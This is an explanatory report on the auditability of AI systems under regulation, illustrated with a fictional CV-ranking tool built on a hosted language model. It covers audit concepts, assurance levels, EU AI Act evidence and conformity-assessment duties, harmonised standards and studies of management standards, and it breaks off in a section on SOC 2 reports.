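# Auditability of AI systems under regulation: documented processes and verifiable evidence

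## What an AI audit is and what makes a system auditable

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. According to the survey *Auditing of AI* (2024), regulators can use audits to establish whether a system meets the law, developers can use them to reduce the risks of their own technology, and others can use them to decide how to deal with a company. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can carry out such a check and reach a justified conclusion. People use both terms loosely. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund (an American policy institute), finds no settled understanding of what an "algorithmic audit" is. Lawmakers who write "audit" into a statute may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with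 access to the data.

A fictional company of 12 people sells a tool for ranking CVs. An employer uploads a job advertisement and the CVs it has received. The tool sends each CV, with instructions the company wrote, to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. Another firm developed the model, runs it on its own servers and charges for each use, which makes it a hosted model. The model returns a score for each applicant, and a recruiter at the employer sees the applicants in order of score. The company has customers in the European Union and New York City, and nobody on its staff works full-time on compliance. The company controls its instructions, scoring scheme and software, but it did not train the model, cannot look inside it and does not decide when the supplier changes it.

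### The parts and steps of an audit

Every audit has criteria, evidence, an auditor and a conclusion. The usual vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose guidelines cover audits of management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. The draft of the current edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), defines criteria as the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. These may come from a law, a contract or the company's own policies. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then considers all the findings together to reach a conclusion. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, a glossary entry with ISO's general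 definition, adds that the people who carry out the audit must not be responsible for what they audit.

Suppose the CV-ranking company's contract promises customers that recruiters can open every CV, whatever its score. That promise is a criterion. The auditor draws 200 vacancies from the logs and sees that the tool hid the lowest-scoring CVs altogether in 14 of them. The log entries are the evidence, and the mismatch with the contract is a finding. The auditor concludes that the company broke its promise in the period examined.

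There are two kinds of evidence about an AI system. Process documentation records how people designed, tested, approved and managed the system. Outcome verification checks what the system does, by testing it or by examining its results in use. For the CV-ranking tool, a signed policy on bias testing is process documentation, while a count of the women and men whom the tool placed near the top of last year's lists is outcome verification. A tool can rank badly despite complete documentation, or rank well without any. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) make a similar distinction between broad auditing, which examines the governance behind a system, and narrow auditing, which probes its outputs. They note that an outsider can do a narrow audit without the developer's approval, but a broad audit needs cooperation.

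The order of work is fairly standard, and ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the edition now in force, list the same steps as the draft. An audit of the CV-ranking company would begin with a conversation in which the lead auditor confirms the authority to audit and agrees the scope, the criteria, the access and the treatment of confidential information. To agree the scope, the parties have to settle which version of the tool, which months and which customers the audit covers, and whether it includes the supplier's model. The auditor then judges whether the audit is feasible with the information, cooperation and time available. If it is not, the auditor should propose an alternative to the client. This check should identify an unauditable system before anyone has paid for a report.

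If the audit goes ahead, the auditor reads the company's documents, writes a plan that puts the most effort where the risk is greatest, divides the work among the team and holds an opening meeting with management. The team then collects evidence through interviews, observation and documents, using samples because time is limited. It checks with the company that the evidence for each failure to meet a criterion is accurate, and records any remaining disagreement. The report sets out the scope, the criteria, the findings with their evidence and the conclusion, along with a warning that the sample may not be representative. After the report, the company usually decides what to correct, within an agreed time, and someone then has to verify that the corrections were made and worked, possibly at the next audit.

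In a note to the draft, ISO warns against treating a management system audit as a legal compliance audit, which limits this scheme's use for AI law. A company's management system can meet an ISO standard without anyone having checked it against a statute.

### Other kinds of check, and who carries them out

Several other activities go by the name of audit, or feed into one. Applied to the CV-ranking tool, they differ as follows.

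| Activity | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How often does the tool put a qualified applicant in the bottom half? | A measurement |
| Audit | Do the tool and the company meet the stated requirements? | A conclusion, with findings and evidence |
| Certification | Will an outside body vouch that the company meets a standard? | A certificate |
| Inspection | What state is this particular item in today? | A record of what the inspector saw |
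| Impact assessment | Whom could the tool harm, and how? | A forecast of risks, with planned measures |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and reserves "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An evaluation has no pass mark of its own. An audit may draw on both evaluation and verification, and a certification normally builds on an audit and adds a public statement. Audits and inspections are harder to tell apart, but "inspection" usually means examining one object or site at one moment, often under a public authority's legal powers. An impact assessment considers future effects, and companies often write their own. In EU product law, a conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale,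 that a product meets EU requirements. Only some conformity assessments involve an outside party.

Audits also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation checks itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a company of 12, the person who checks the bias tests may well be the person who wrote them, and ISO concedes that full independence may be impossible in small organisations. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party checks the organisation. For example, a bank might send a consultant to examine the CV-ranking company before signing a contract, with the consultant acting for the bank. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation, such as a certification body or a government agency, does the checking. Internal audits can be thorough, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard them as credible and seldom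 see their results. How independent an outside auditor is when the audited company pays for the audit is a separate question.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can examine the same company against the same criteria and justify quite different degrees of confidence. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion that the company "has complied, in all material respects" with a given law. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied.

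Reasonable assurance takes considerably more work than limited assurance. Suppose the CV-ranking company states that a person reviews every change to its scoring instructions before release. An auditor giving limited assurance has to consider how the company arrived at that statement, identify where it is likely to be wrong and look there. An auditor giving reasonable assurance must also examine how the company designed the review step (a control, in audit language) and do more than ask the staff to confirm that the step exists. If the opinion depends on the control working, the auditor has to test whether it worked during the period. Even under limited assurance, an auditor who finds signs of a material error must pursue them until the matter is clear.

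Under the accountants' standard, a company that lacks the evidence for reasonable assurance cannot buy the cheaper limited assurance instead, because a subject that is unfit for the first is also unfit for the second. For the most advanced AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale of four levels, graded by how much the auditor takes on trust. They place the best current practice in AI at the lowest level. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

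### What makes a system auditable

Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They combine two earlier ideas. Li and Goel (2024) stress disclosure in their systematic review, *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI*. Verma and colleagues quote their definition, under which auditability allows "interested third parties to probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior". Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, stress record-keeping and prefer the term "reviewability". A process is reviewable if its operators keep technical and organisational records at every stage, from commissioning through model building and use to later investigation, so that others can assess whether it was lawful and worked as intended.

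*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) offers a narrower, rival definition of auditability as the auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions about a system. This is in one respect more useful than the broader definitions, because it ties auditability to a question. The same system can therefore be auditable for one requirement but not for another, which the broader definitions allow for but do not make explicit.

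An auditor reaches a conclusion by comparing evidence with criteria. For a system to be auditable, the criteria must therefore be ones it could meet or fail, the evidence must exist, and the auditor must be able to obtain that evidence without relying on the company's word.

Audit criteria must be precise enough that a result can clearly breach them. "The tool shall treat applicants fairly" is too loose to meet that test. A more precise rule would require the tool to place women in the top fifth of its lists at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If 1,000 men and 600 women apply and the top fifth contains 220 men and 100 women, the rates are 22% and 16.7%, the ratio is 0.76 and the tool fails. Under the accountants' standard, suitable criteria allow different auditors to reach reasonably consistent results, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. As an exception, auditors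 may presume that criteria in a statute are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, even though statutes are often vague. A precise criterion can also be the wrong one. Waltersdorfer and colleagues note that many popular fairness tools build in the American four-fifths rule for employment, which does not suit other legal systems.

Records have to exist before anyone asks for them. An auditor who arrives in October cannot recreate what the tool showed a recruiter in March if nobody stored it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants lists several reasons evidence goes missing, including late appointment of the auditor, short retention periods and poor information systems. Cobbe and colleagues describe another reason, unwitting opacity, in which the people who build and run a system never think to record the organisational side of it. They recommend keeping records that are relevant, accurate,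 proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will review them, because recording everything threatens privacy and can bury the useful information.

In practice this means starting with a question and working out which records are needed to answer it. One of the projects behind *AuditMAI* involved a tool that extracts key details from environmental permits for a federal agency. Its operators wanted to know how the tool's average confidence in each type of detail changed over time. To find out, they needed the software to store the confidence values, along with version numbers and timestamps, as it ran. Waltersdorfer and colleagues call such records dynamic, as opposed to static documents such as a note of a design decision.

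The remaining condition is access to people as well as files. Under the accountants' standard, an auditor deciding whether to take on the work may ask the company to acknowledge its duty to provide all relevant information and unrestricted access to the staff the auditor needs to question. Access can be harder to get when a supplier owns the system. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it. They advise buyers to secure a way to audit suppliers or compel information from them. A 12-person company may have little chance of getting a large model developer to agree to this.

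Auditability overlaps with transparency, explainability and accountability. Transparency is the availability of information about a system. A company can publish a lot of information that nobody is able to check, or it can open its files to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement and tell the public very little. Explainability concerns whether people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. Accountability, as Cobbe and colleagues define it following the political scientist Mark Bovens, is a relationship in which an actor answers to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can judge the answer and impose consequences. An audit can inform the forum, but the maker of an auditable system may still be unaccountable if no one has the power to act on the audit report.

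### Testing the definition

If the CV-ranking company replaced the language model with a simple formula that gave points for each year of experience and for a degree, the model would be fully interpretable. An auditor could read the formula, work out the score of any CV, and so check a rule such as "the score must not depend on age". But if the company kept no logs, the tool would be almost unauditable against criteria about past conduct. The auditor could not establish whether this formula was the one in use in March, which CVs went into it, or whether recruiters ever looked past the first page of results. Cobbe and colleagues argue that faults often originate outside the model, in the purpose people used it for or the assumptions they made about it.

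A company might use the same opaque language model but keep complete logs of every CV, instruction, model version, score and recruiter's decision. Nobody could say why the model ranked one applicant above another, but the auditor could still calculate selection rates for women and men, confirm which information the model received and check whether a person made the final decision. Cobbe and colleagues defend this kind of review by analogy with English administrative law, where courts generally examine whether a public body followed a proper process and do not need to know what the official was thinking. The analogy holds for many legal requirements but is weaker where a criterion concerns the reasoning itself. If the tool must not use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, logs alone may not show whether it complies, and the auditor will need to run experiments on the model.

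COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and its formula is secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed its results and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The developer disputed the charge of bias. Verma and colleagues treat the ProPublica work as an audit, but they also present COMPAS as a failure of auditability. Both descriptions can be right if auditability depends on the criterion. Outsiders could compare error rates by race but could not examine the basis of any one defendant's score.

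The company's actual product is harder to audit because it is built on a hosted model. Suppose an auditor finds in March that the tool meets the 80% rule, and in April the supplier alters the model without notice and keeps the same name. The company's logs still look complete to the company, but the version they record no longer identifies what produced the scores. The March finding therefore supports no conclusion about May, though it may still be true of March, and the company cannot tell the auditor about a change it doesn't know happened. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions about AI can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions fail. For the CV-ranking tool, the obvious assumption to state is that the supplier's model has stayed the same. To check it, the company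 would need either a fixed version and a promise of notice from the supplier, or a set of test CVs that it reruns regularly to catch a shift in the scores.

Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too. This requirement seems right for claims about training data or security, which only the supplier can substantiate. It seems too strong for selection rates, because an auditor can calculate them from the tool's own results, whatever model produced them, as long as the conclusion is limited to the period the records cover.

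## What the EU AI Act requires a provider to show

Most of the EU's criteria for auditing the CV-ranking tool come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems and makes the provider responsible for most of the evidence. A provider is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The 12-person company is therefore the provider of its tool, even though another firm trained the model inside it. The employer that uses the tool is a deployer and has fewer duties.

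An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a medical device, toy or lift, or is itself such a product, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess the product. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III to the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including recruitment tools), essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

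Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes an exception to the high-risk classification for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exception never covers a system that profiles people. The CV-ranking tool scores applicants on their personal qualities, which is hard to distinguish from profiling, so the company should assume its tool is high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons before selling the system and give them to the authorities on request.

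None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The evidence a provider must produce

Some of the duties leave an auditor with a description of how the provider works, some with a measurement, and several with both.

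| Duty | Described process | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | How the provider finds, rates and reduces risks | Tests against thresholds set in advance |
| Data governance (Article 10) | How it chose, prepared and checked its data | Data that are representative and as free of errors as possible |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Design choices, development steps, oversight measures | Accuracy figures, test logs, signed test reports |
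| Logging (Article 12) | None | Raw records from which someone can calculate results |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Measures against errors and attacks | Accuracy levels, declared to users |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written policies and procedures | None of its own |
| Retention (Articles 18 and 19) | Documents, for ten years | Logs, for at least six months |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | A monitoring plan | Data on performance in use |

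Of the Act's requirements, risk management comes closest to a test with a pass mark. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life. Before sale, it must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Because the threshold must be set in advance, an auditor can compare its date with the date of the test to check whether the provider changed it after seeing the result.

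The provider chooses both the metric and the threshold. The CV-ranking company could apply the 80% rule to women and men, a stricter ratio or some other measure. An auditor who thought the company had chosen badly would have to argue that the threshold was not "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the tool. Article 15 has the same weakness. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a statement of accuracy in the instructions for use, but sets no figure.

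The data governance rules cover both the provider's process and the standard its data must meet. The provider must be able to account for where its training, validation and test data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and how it looked for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. An auditor with access to the data can check whether they are representative. If a system is developed without training a model, the duty covers only the test data. This lighter rule may apply to the CV-ranking company because it trained nothing, but someone else trained the model inside its tool, and the wording leaves unclear whether that training counts.

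Testing for ethnic bias is also difficult because ethnicity belongs to the special categories of personal data, which EU law normally forbids companies to process. (Sex does not, so the company can compare men and women without special permission.) The amended Act lets a provider process special-category data when no other data would reveal the bias. The provider must keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These safeguards protect applicants, but they may leave an outside auditor with the reported selection rates and without the records used to calculate them.

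The technical documentation brings together most of the other evidence. The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires it to show that the system complies and to give authorities and outside assessors the information they need to judge compliance. Small and mid-sized firms may use a simplified form. The minimum contents, set out in the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, include the system's version and purpose, the reasons for the main design choices, any pre-trained tools from other firms and a record of changes. Much of the list concerns results, including the system's accuracy for the specific groups it will be used on, metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The signatures let an auditor question a named person about a report, which an anonymous policy document doesn't allow, but they don't guarantee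 that the figures are right.

An auditor needs logs to recalculate such figures. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The CV-ranking company must therefore work out for itself what to record. It has good reason to include the version of the supplier's model, because the logs would be unlikely to reveal a substantial modification without it.

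The retention rules limit how far back an auditor can look. A provider must keep its documentation for ten years after it places the system on the market. It must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If six months was a suitable period, an auditor who asks in October about a vacancy in March could find complete design documents but no logs, even though the company broke no retention rule.

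Quality management is the most procedural of the duties. Article 17 requires written policies and instructions on matters including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. The provider must state which tests it runs and how often, but the results are recorded elsewhere. By contrast, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, under a plan included in the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for that plan by 2 September 2027. For the CV-ranking tool, useful monitoring depends on employers sharing outcomes, such as whom they interviewed.

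### The two assessment routes

Before sale, the provider must put its system through a conformity assessment. The Act contains two procedures of its own.

Under internal control, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outsider involved. *Annex VI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, examine its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verify that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. If these checks succeed, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules.

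The second procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Under *Annex VII*, the provider submits its quality management documents and the technical documentation for each system, and declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, then examines the technical documentation.

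The notified body receives full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant to its task, through a remote connection if appropriate. It may demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

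The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. The body also periodically audits the quality management system, with access to the provider's premises, and may retest certified systems during these audits.

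On paper, the main difference between the routes is that Annex VII allows an outside notified body to reject the provider's test results and run new tests, while under Annex VI the provider reviews its own results.

### Which systems take which route

*Article 43* sets which procedure applies to each system. The European Commission's page for the article still shows the wording for regulated products that the Omnibus has replaced, so the last two rows of this table follow the amended law.

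| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, harmonised standards fully applied | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Optional |
| Biometric systems, standards missing, restricted or only partly applied | Annex VII | Notified body |
| All other Annex III uses, including recruitment | Annex VI | None |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products (Annex I, Section A) | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |
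| AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery (Annex I, Section B) | The product law alone | Depends on the product law |

Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. For a tool that decides who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview, the provider does its own assessment before selling it.

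Conformity assessment is more complicated for regulated products because the procedure depends on the product law. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the procedures through each law. Most of these laws draw on eight standard modules, lettered A to H, which differ in how much the manufacturer does alone and how closely an outside body is involved. Medical devices have their own procedures. Every procedure incorporates the AI requirements and the Annex VII rules on access to data, further tests and access to the model.

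The 2026 amendment strengthened this assessment by adding the assessment and periodic audit of the provider's quality management system, which the original wording had left out. It also confirmed that a manufacturer need not use an outside body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission can adopt) covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

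AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue that this classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of the borrowed procedures suit AI systems at all. The European Parliament and Council have since increased the reliance on product law for machinery by moving it from Section A to Section B. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

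### The CV-ranking company's assessment

The provider must use internal control, which means assessing its own compliance. It can buy a voluntary audit, but the Act does not let it replace its own assessment with one by a notified body.

The provider of a tool that scores CVs would first choose metrics and thresholds, including a threshold for differences between women and men, and then test the tool on CVs like those its customers receive. It would put the signed and dated results in the technical documentation, along with the instructions it gives the model and its reasons for the scoring scheme. It would also write procedures for testing, complaints and incidents, make the three checks in Annex VI, sign the declaration of conformity and register the tool in an EU database.

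The file is weakest on the hosted model, because the company can describe how it uses the model but knows little about the training data or the supplier's own tests. The Act helps somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. From December 2027, even a small customer will be able to cite a legal obligation on both sides when it asks for notice of changes to the model.

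Such changes matter because a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale, and an update by another company's engineers is unlikely to count as one. The provider would have to rerun its tests to find out whether the update affects compliance. If the scores stayed within its thresholds, it could reasonably conclude that the old assessment was still valid.

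### Harmonised standards

Phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" do not give an auditor a precise criterion. EU product law normally leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC are responsible for those on AI. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has its reference published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. An authority may still prove that the provider falls short, and providers may choose to show compliance in another way.

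The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed them up by skipping the formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, had gone well. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. The two organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary.

The draft quality management standard prEN 18286 is now EN 18286:2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. The Estonian standards body EVS describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. Its requirements are written for the Act, unlike those of the international AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

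Other standards are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The entry for the logging standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, lists 30 May 2027 and shows that the draft reached enquiry in May 2026, though it was due to do so in February 2025. If the logging standard is published on time, about six months will remain before the duties begin for the Commission to review it and companies to adapt. Another draft, prEN 18285, would help auditors most directly. The German electrical engineering association VDE expects it to set out the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements.

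The only standard now in place covers quality management, the duty least related to what a system does. By following it, the CV-ranking company can gain a presumption that its procedures are in order, but not that its tool is accurate or its data representative. For those requirements, it must describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation, and an auditor must judge them without an agreed benchmark. Biometric providers can use internal control only if they have applied standards or common specifications for the requirements on the system itself, which the quality management standard does not cover. If the rules applied today, all of these providers would need a notified body.

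### The postponement and the shortage of notified bodies

The duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Less than a month before the first date, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. They attributed the delay to standards and guidance being late and national authorities and assessment arrangements being set up slowly, which together had made compliance more costly than expected.

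The delay may last much longer for existing products. If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. If the CV-ranking company sells its tool before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can keep selling the tool without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if they haven't changed. The exemption gives companies some reason not to improve old products. For years, auditors will also have to start by establishing when a system reached the market and what has changed since. It is unclear whether a new version of the supplier's model would count as a significant change to the tool's design.

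Notified bodies are also behind schedule. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation under the AI Act could start only once the EU and member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. Team-NB expects bottlenecks because less than two years would then remain to designate the bodies and assess the products. Its members have an interest in simpler designation, but the legislators' reasons for the delay support its warning.

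As a stopgap, the amendment allows bodies already notified under a product law in Section A to assess the AI in those products, provided that their existing notification covered certain of the Act's requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. If that reading is right, the power will lapse about six months before the duties for these products begin, and a body still waiting for its designation would be unable to carry out assessments when demand is highest. The stopgap does not cover biometric systems, because they have no earlier product law.

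### Whether self-assessment shows more than paperwork

The shortage hardly matters for most Annex III systems, because notified bodies do not assess them. The objection to their assessment route is that it certifies paperwork. All three checks in Annex VI compare documents with the law or the company's conduct with its documents, and the procedure does not require the provider to run the system again. The person who wrote the technical documentation may also approve it. If the CV-ranking company tested its tool on 50 unrepresentative CVs and described the test well, its assessment could lead to the same declaration and CE marking as a careful one.

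Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires real tests, and Annex IV requires their logs and signed reports, so a company that follows the law will have measured something. But under internal control, an outsider has only the company's word that it did so properly.

Defenders of the route can reply that the check comes later, from market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as the authorities' task requires. The authorities can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess conformity and if testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. General EU law on market surveillance also lets them inspect premises unannounced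 and acquire products under a cover identity to examine them. An authority could open an account with the CV-ranking company as an ordinary employer, upload pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores.

Other events can trigger an investigation. Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of fundamental-rights law, and the market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of that part of the Act. National equality bodies can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, and can ask it to organise tests if the documents are not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred.

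These powers are more limited for a hosted model, because the CV-ranking company can hand over its instructions, scoring code and test data but has no training data or model parameters to give. An authority that cannot finish its investigation for this reason may ask the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to obtain the information from the supplier under the separate rules for general-purpose models. If the supplier sold its own CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, and could order access to the system, appoint independent auditors and require the supplier to retain data.

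The reply shows that the company's file can be challenged, because someone with the power to rerun the tests could expose a provider who invents results. It is a weaker answer for the person whose CV the tool ranked last in the meantime. An authority must decide to investigate, with limited staff and many products to police, and nobody can yet say how often that will happen because the duties have not begun. The Act allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to recruitment, credit and the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. At present, their lack of capacity alone would rule out an extension.

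## What process documents can and cannot prove

Much of the file that Annex IV requires of the CV-ranking company describes how people worked, including who chose the test CVs, who approved the scoring instructions, and how staff handled a complaint. The argument for treating these records as evidence about the tool itself has three premises.

1. AI systems harm people because of flaws in how companies develop and manage them.
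2. Sound processes reduce those flaws.
3. Documents show that a company's processes are sound and that its staff followed them.
4. The documents therefore support the claim that the system complies.

There is decent evidence that harm often starts with management. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed people in the EU who build, check or audit machine-learning systems. One data scientist at a bank said that when a model works badly for some groups, the team wants to fix it, the business wants it live, and the matter becomes "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". An auditor who read the minutes of that negotiation would learn something important about the model.

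Other harms can occur even when a company manages its tool well. The supplier of a hosted model may change it overnight, recruiters may use the scores in ways the company forbade, or the model may have learned a behavior in training that no careful team would have thought to look for. A defender of process audits can reply that good managers plan for surprises by requiring notice of changes and monitoring results in use. That works for the supplier's update, which anyone could foresee. But if good management has to include foreseeing every surprise, the claim that it prevents harm becomes true by definition, because someone can always say afterwards that management should have seen the harm coming. The claim would then give an auditor no reason to expect a well-managed tool to be fair.

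### Whether better management changes results

The useful evidence on whether sound processes reduce flaws is mixed. It comes from older standards in other fields, because ISO published its AI management standard only in December 2023.

The most encouraging result concerns ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others, even after the study accounted for each facility's record and for the possibility that cleaner firms are more likely to seek certification. Because ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, this is a fair test of whether requiring a management process improves outcomes.

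King and Lenox (2000) found the opposite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of management practices. At the time, no outsider had to check whether members followed the code. Membership did not appear to speed up environmental improvement, and members may have improved more slowly than other firms. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 matched Californian companies to study the effects of ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted the standard, but total injury costs did not.

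Management rules may help when an outsider checks them, but the studies cover different industries and outcomes, so they can only suggest this. They also measure averages. Even if certified factories pollute less overall, an auditor cannot conclude from its certificate that a particular factory is clean. The same would hold for a well-documented CV-ranking tool.

### Existence, design and operation

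The third premise, that documents show sound processes in use, combines three claims that an auditor has to test separately: that a control exists on paper, that it is well designed, meaning it would prevent or catch the failure if people followed it, and that people did follow it throughout a given period. Evidence for one of these claims often does not help establish the next.

Accountants have built this distinction into the reports that software companies show their customers. In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over areas such as security, confidentiality and privacy. According to Deloitte's *Providing assurance through SOC reports*, a Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date, and companies mostly use it only in their first year. A Type 2 report adds tests of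 whether the controls worked over a period, normally six to twelve months. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) notes that a Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, so a reader can judge how thorough the tests were.

The period an audit report covers matters as much as its type. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026) covers the twelve months to the end of February 2026. OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025) covers only three months, from August to October 2024. If a company reviews its staff's access rights once a quarter, an auditor with a three-month period may have only one review to examine.

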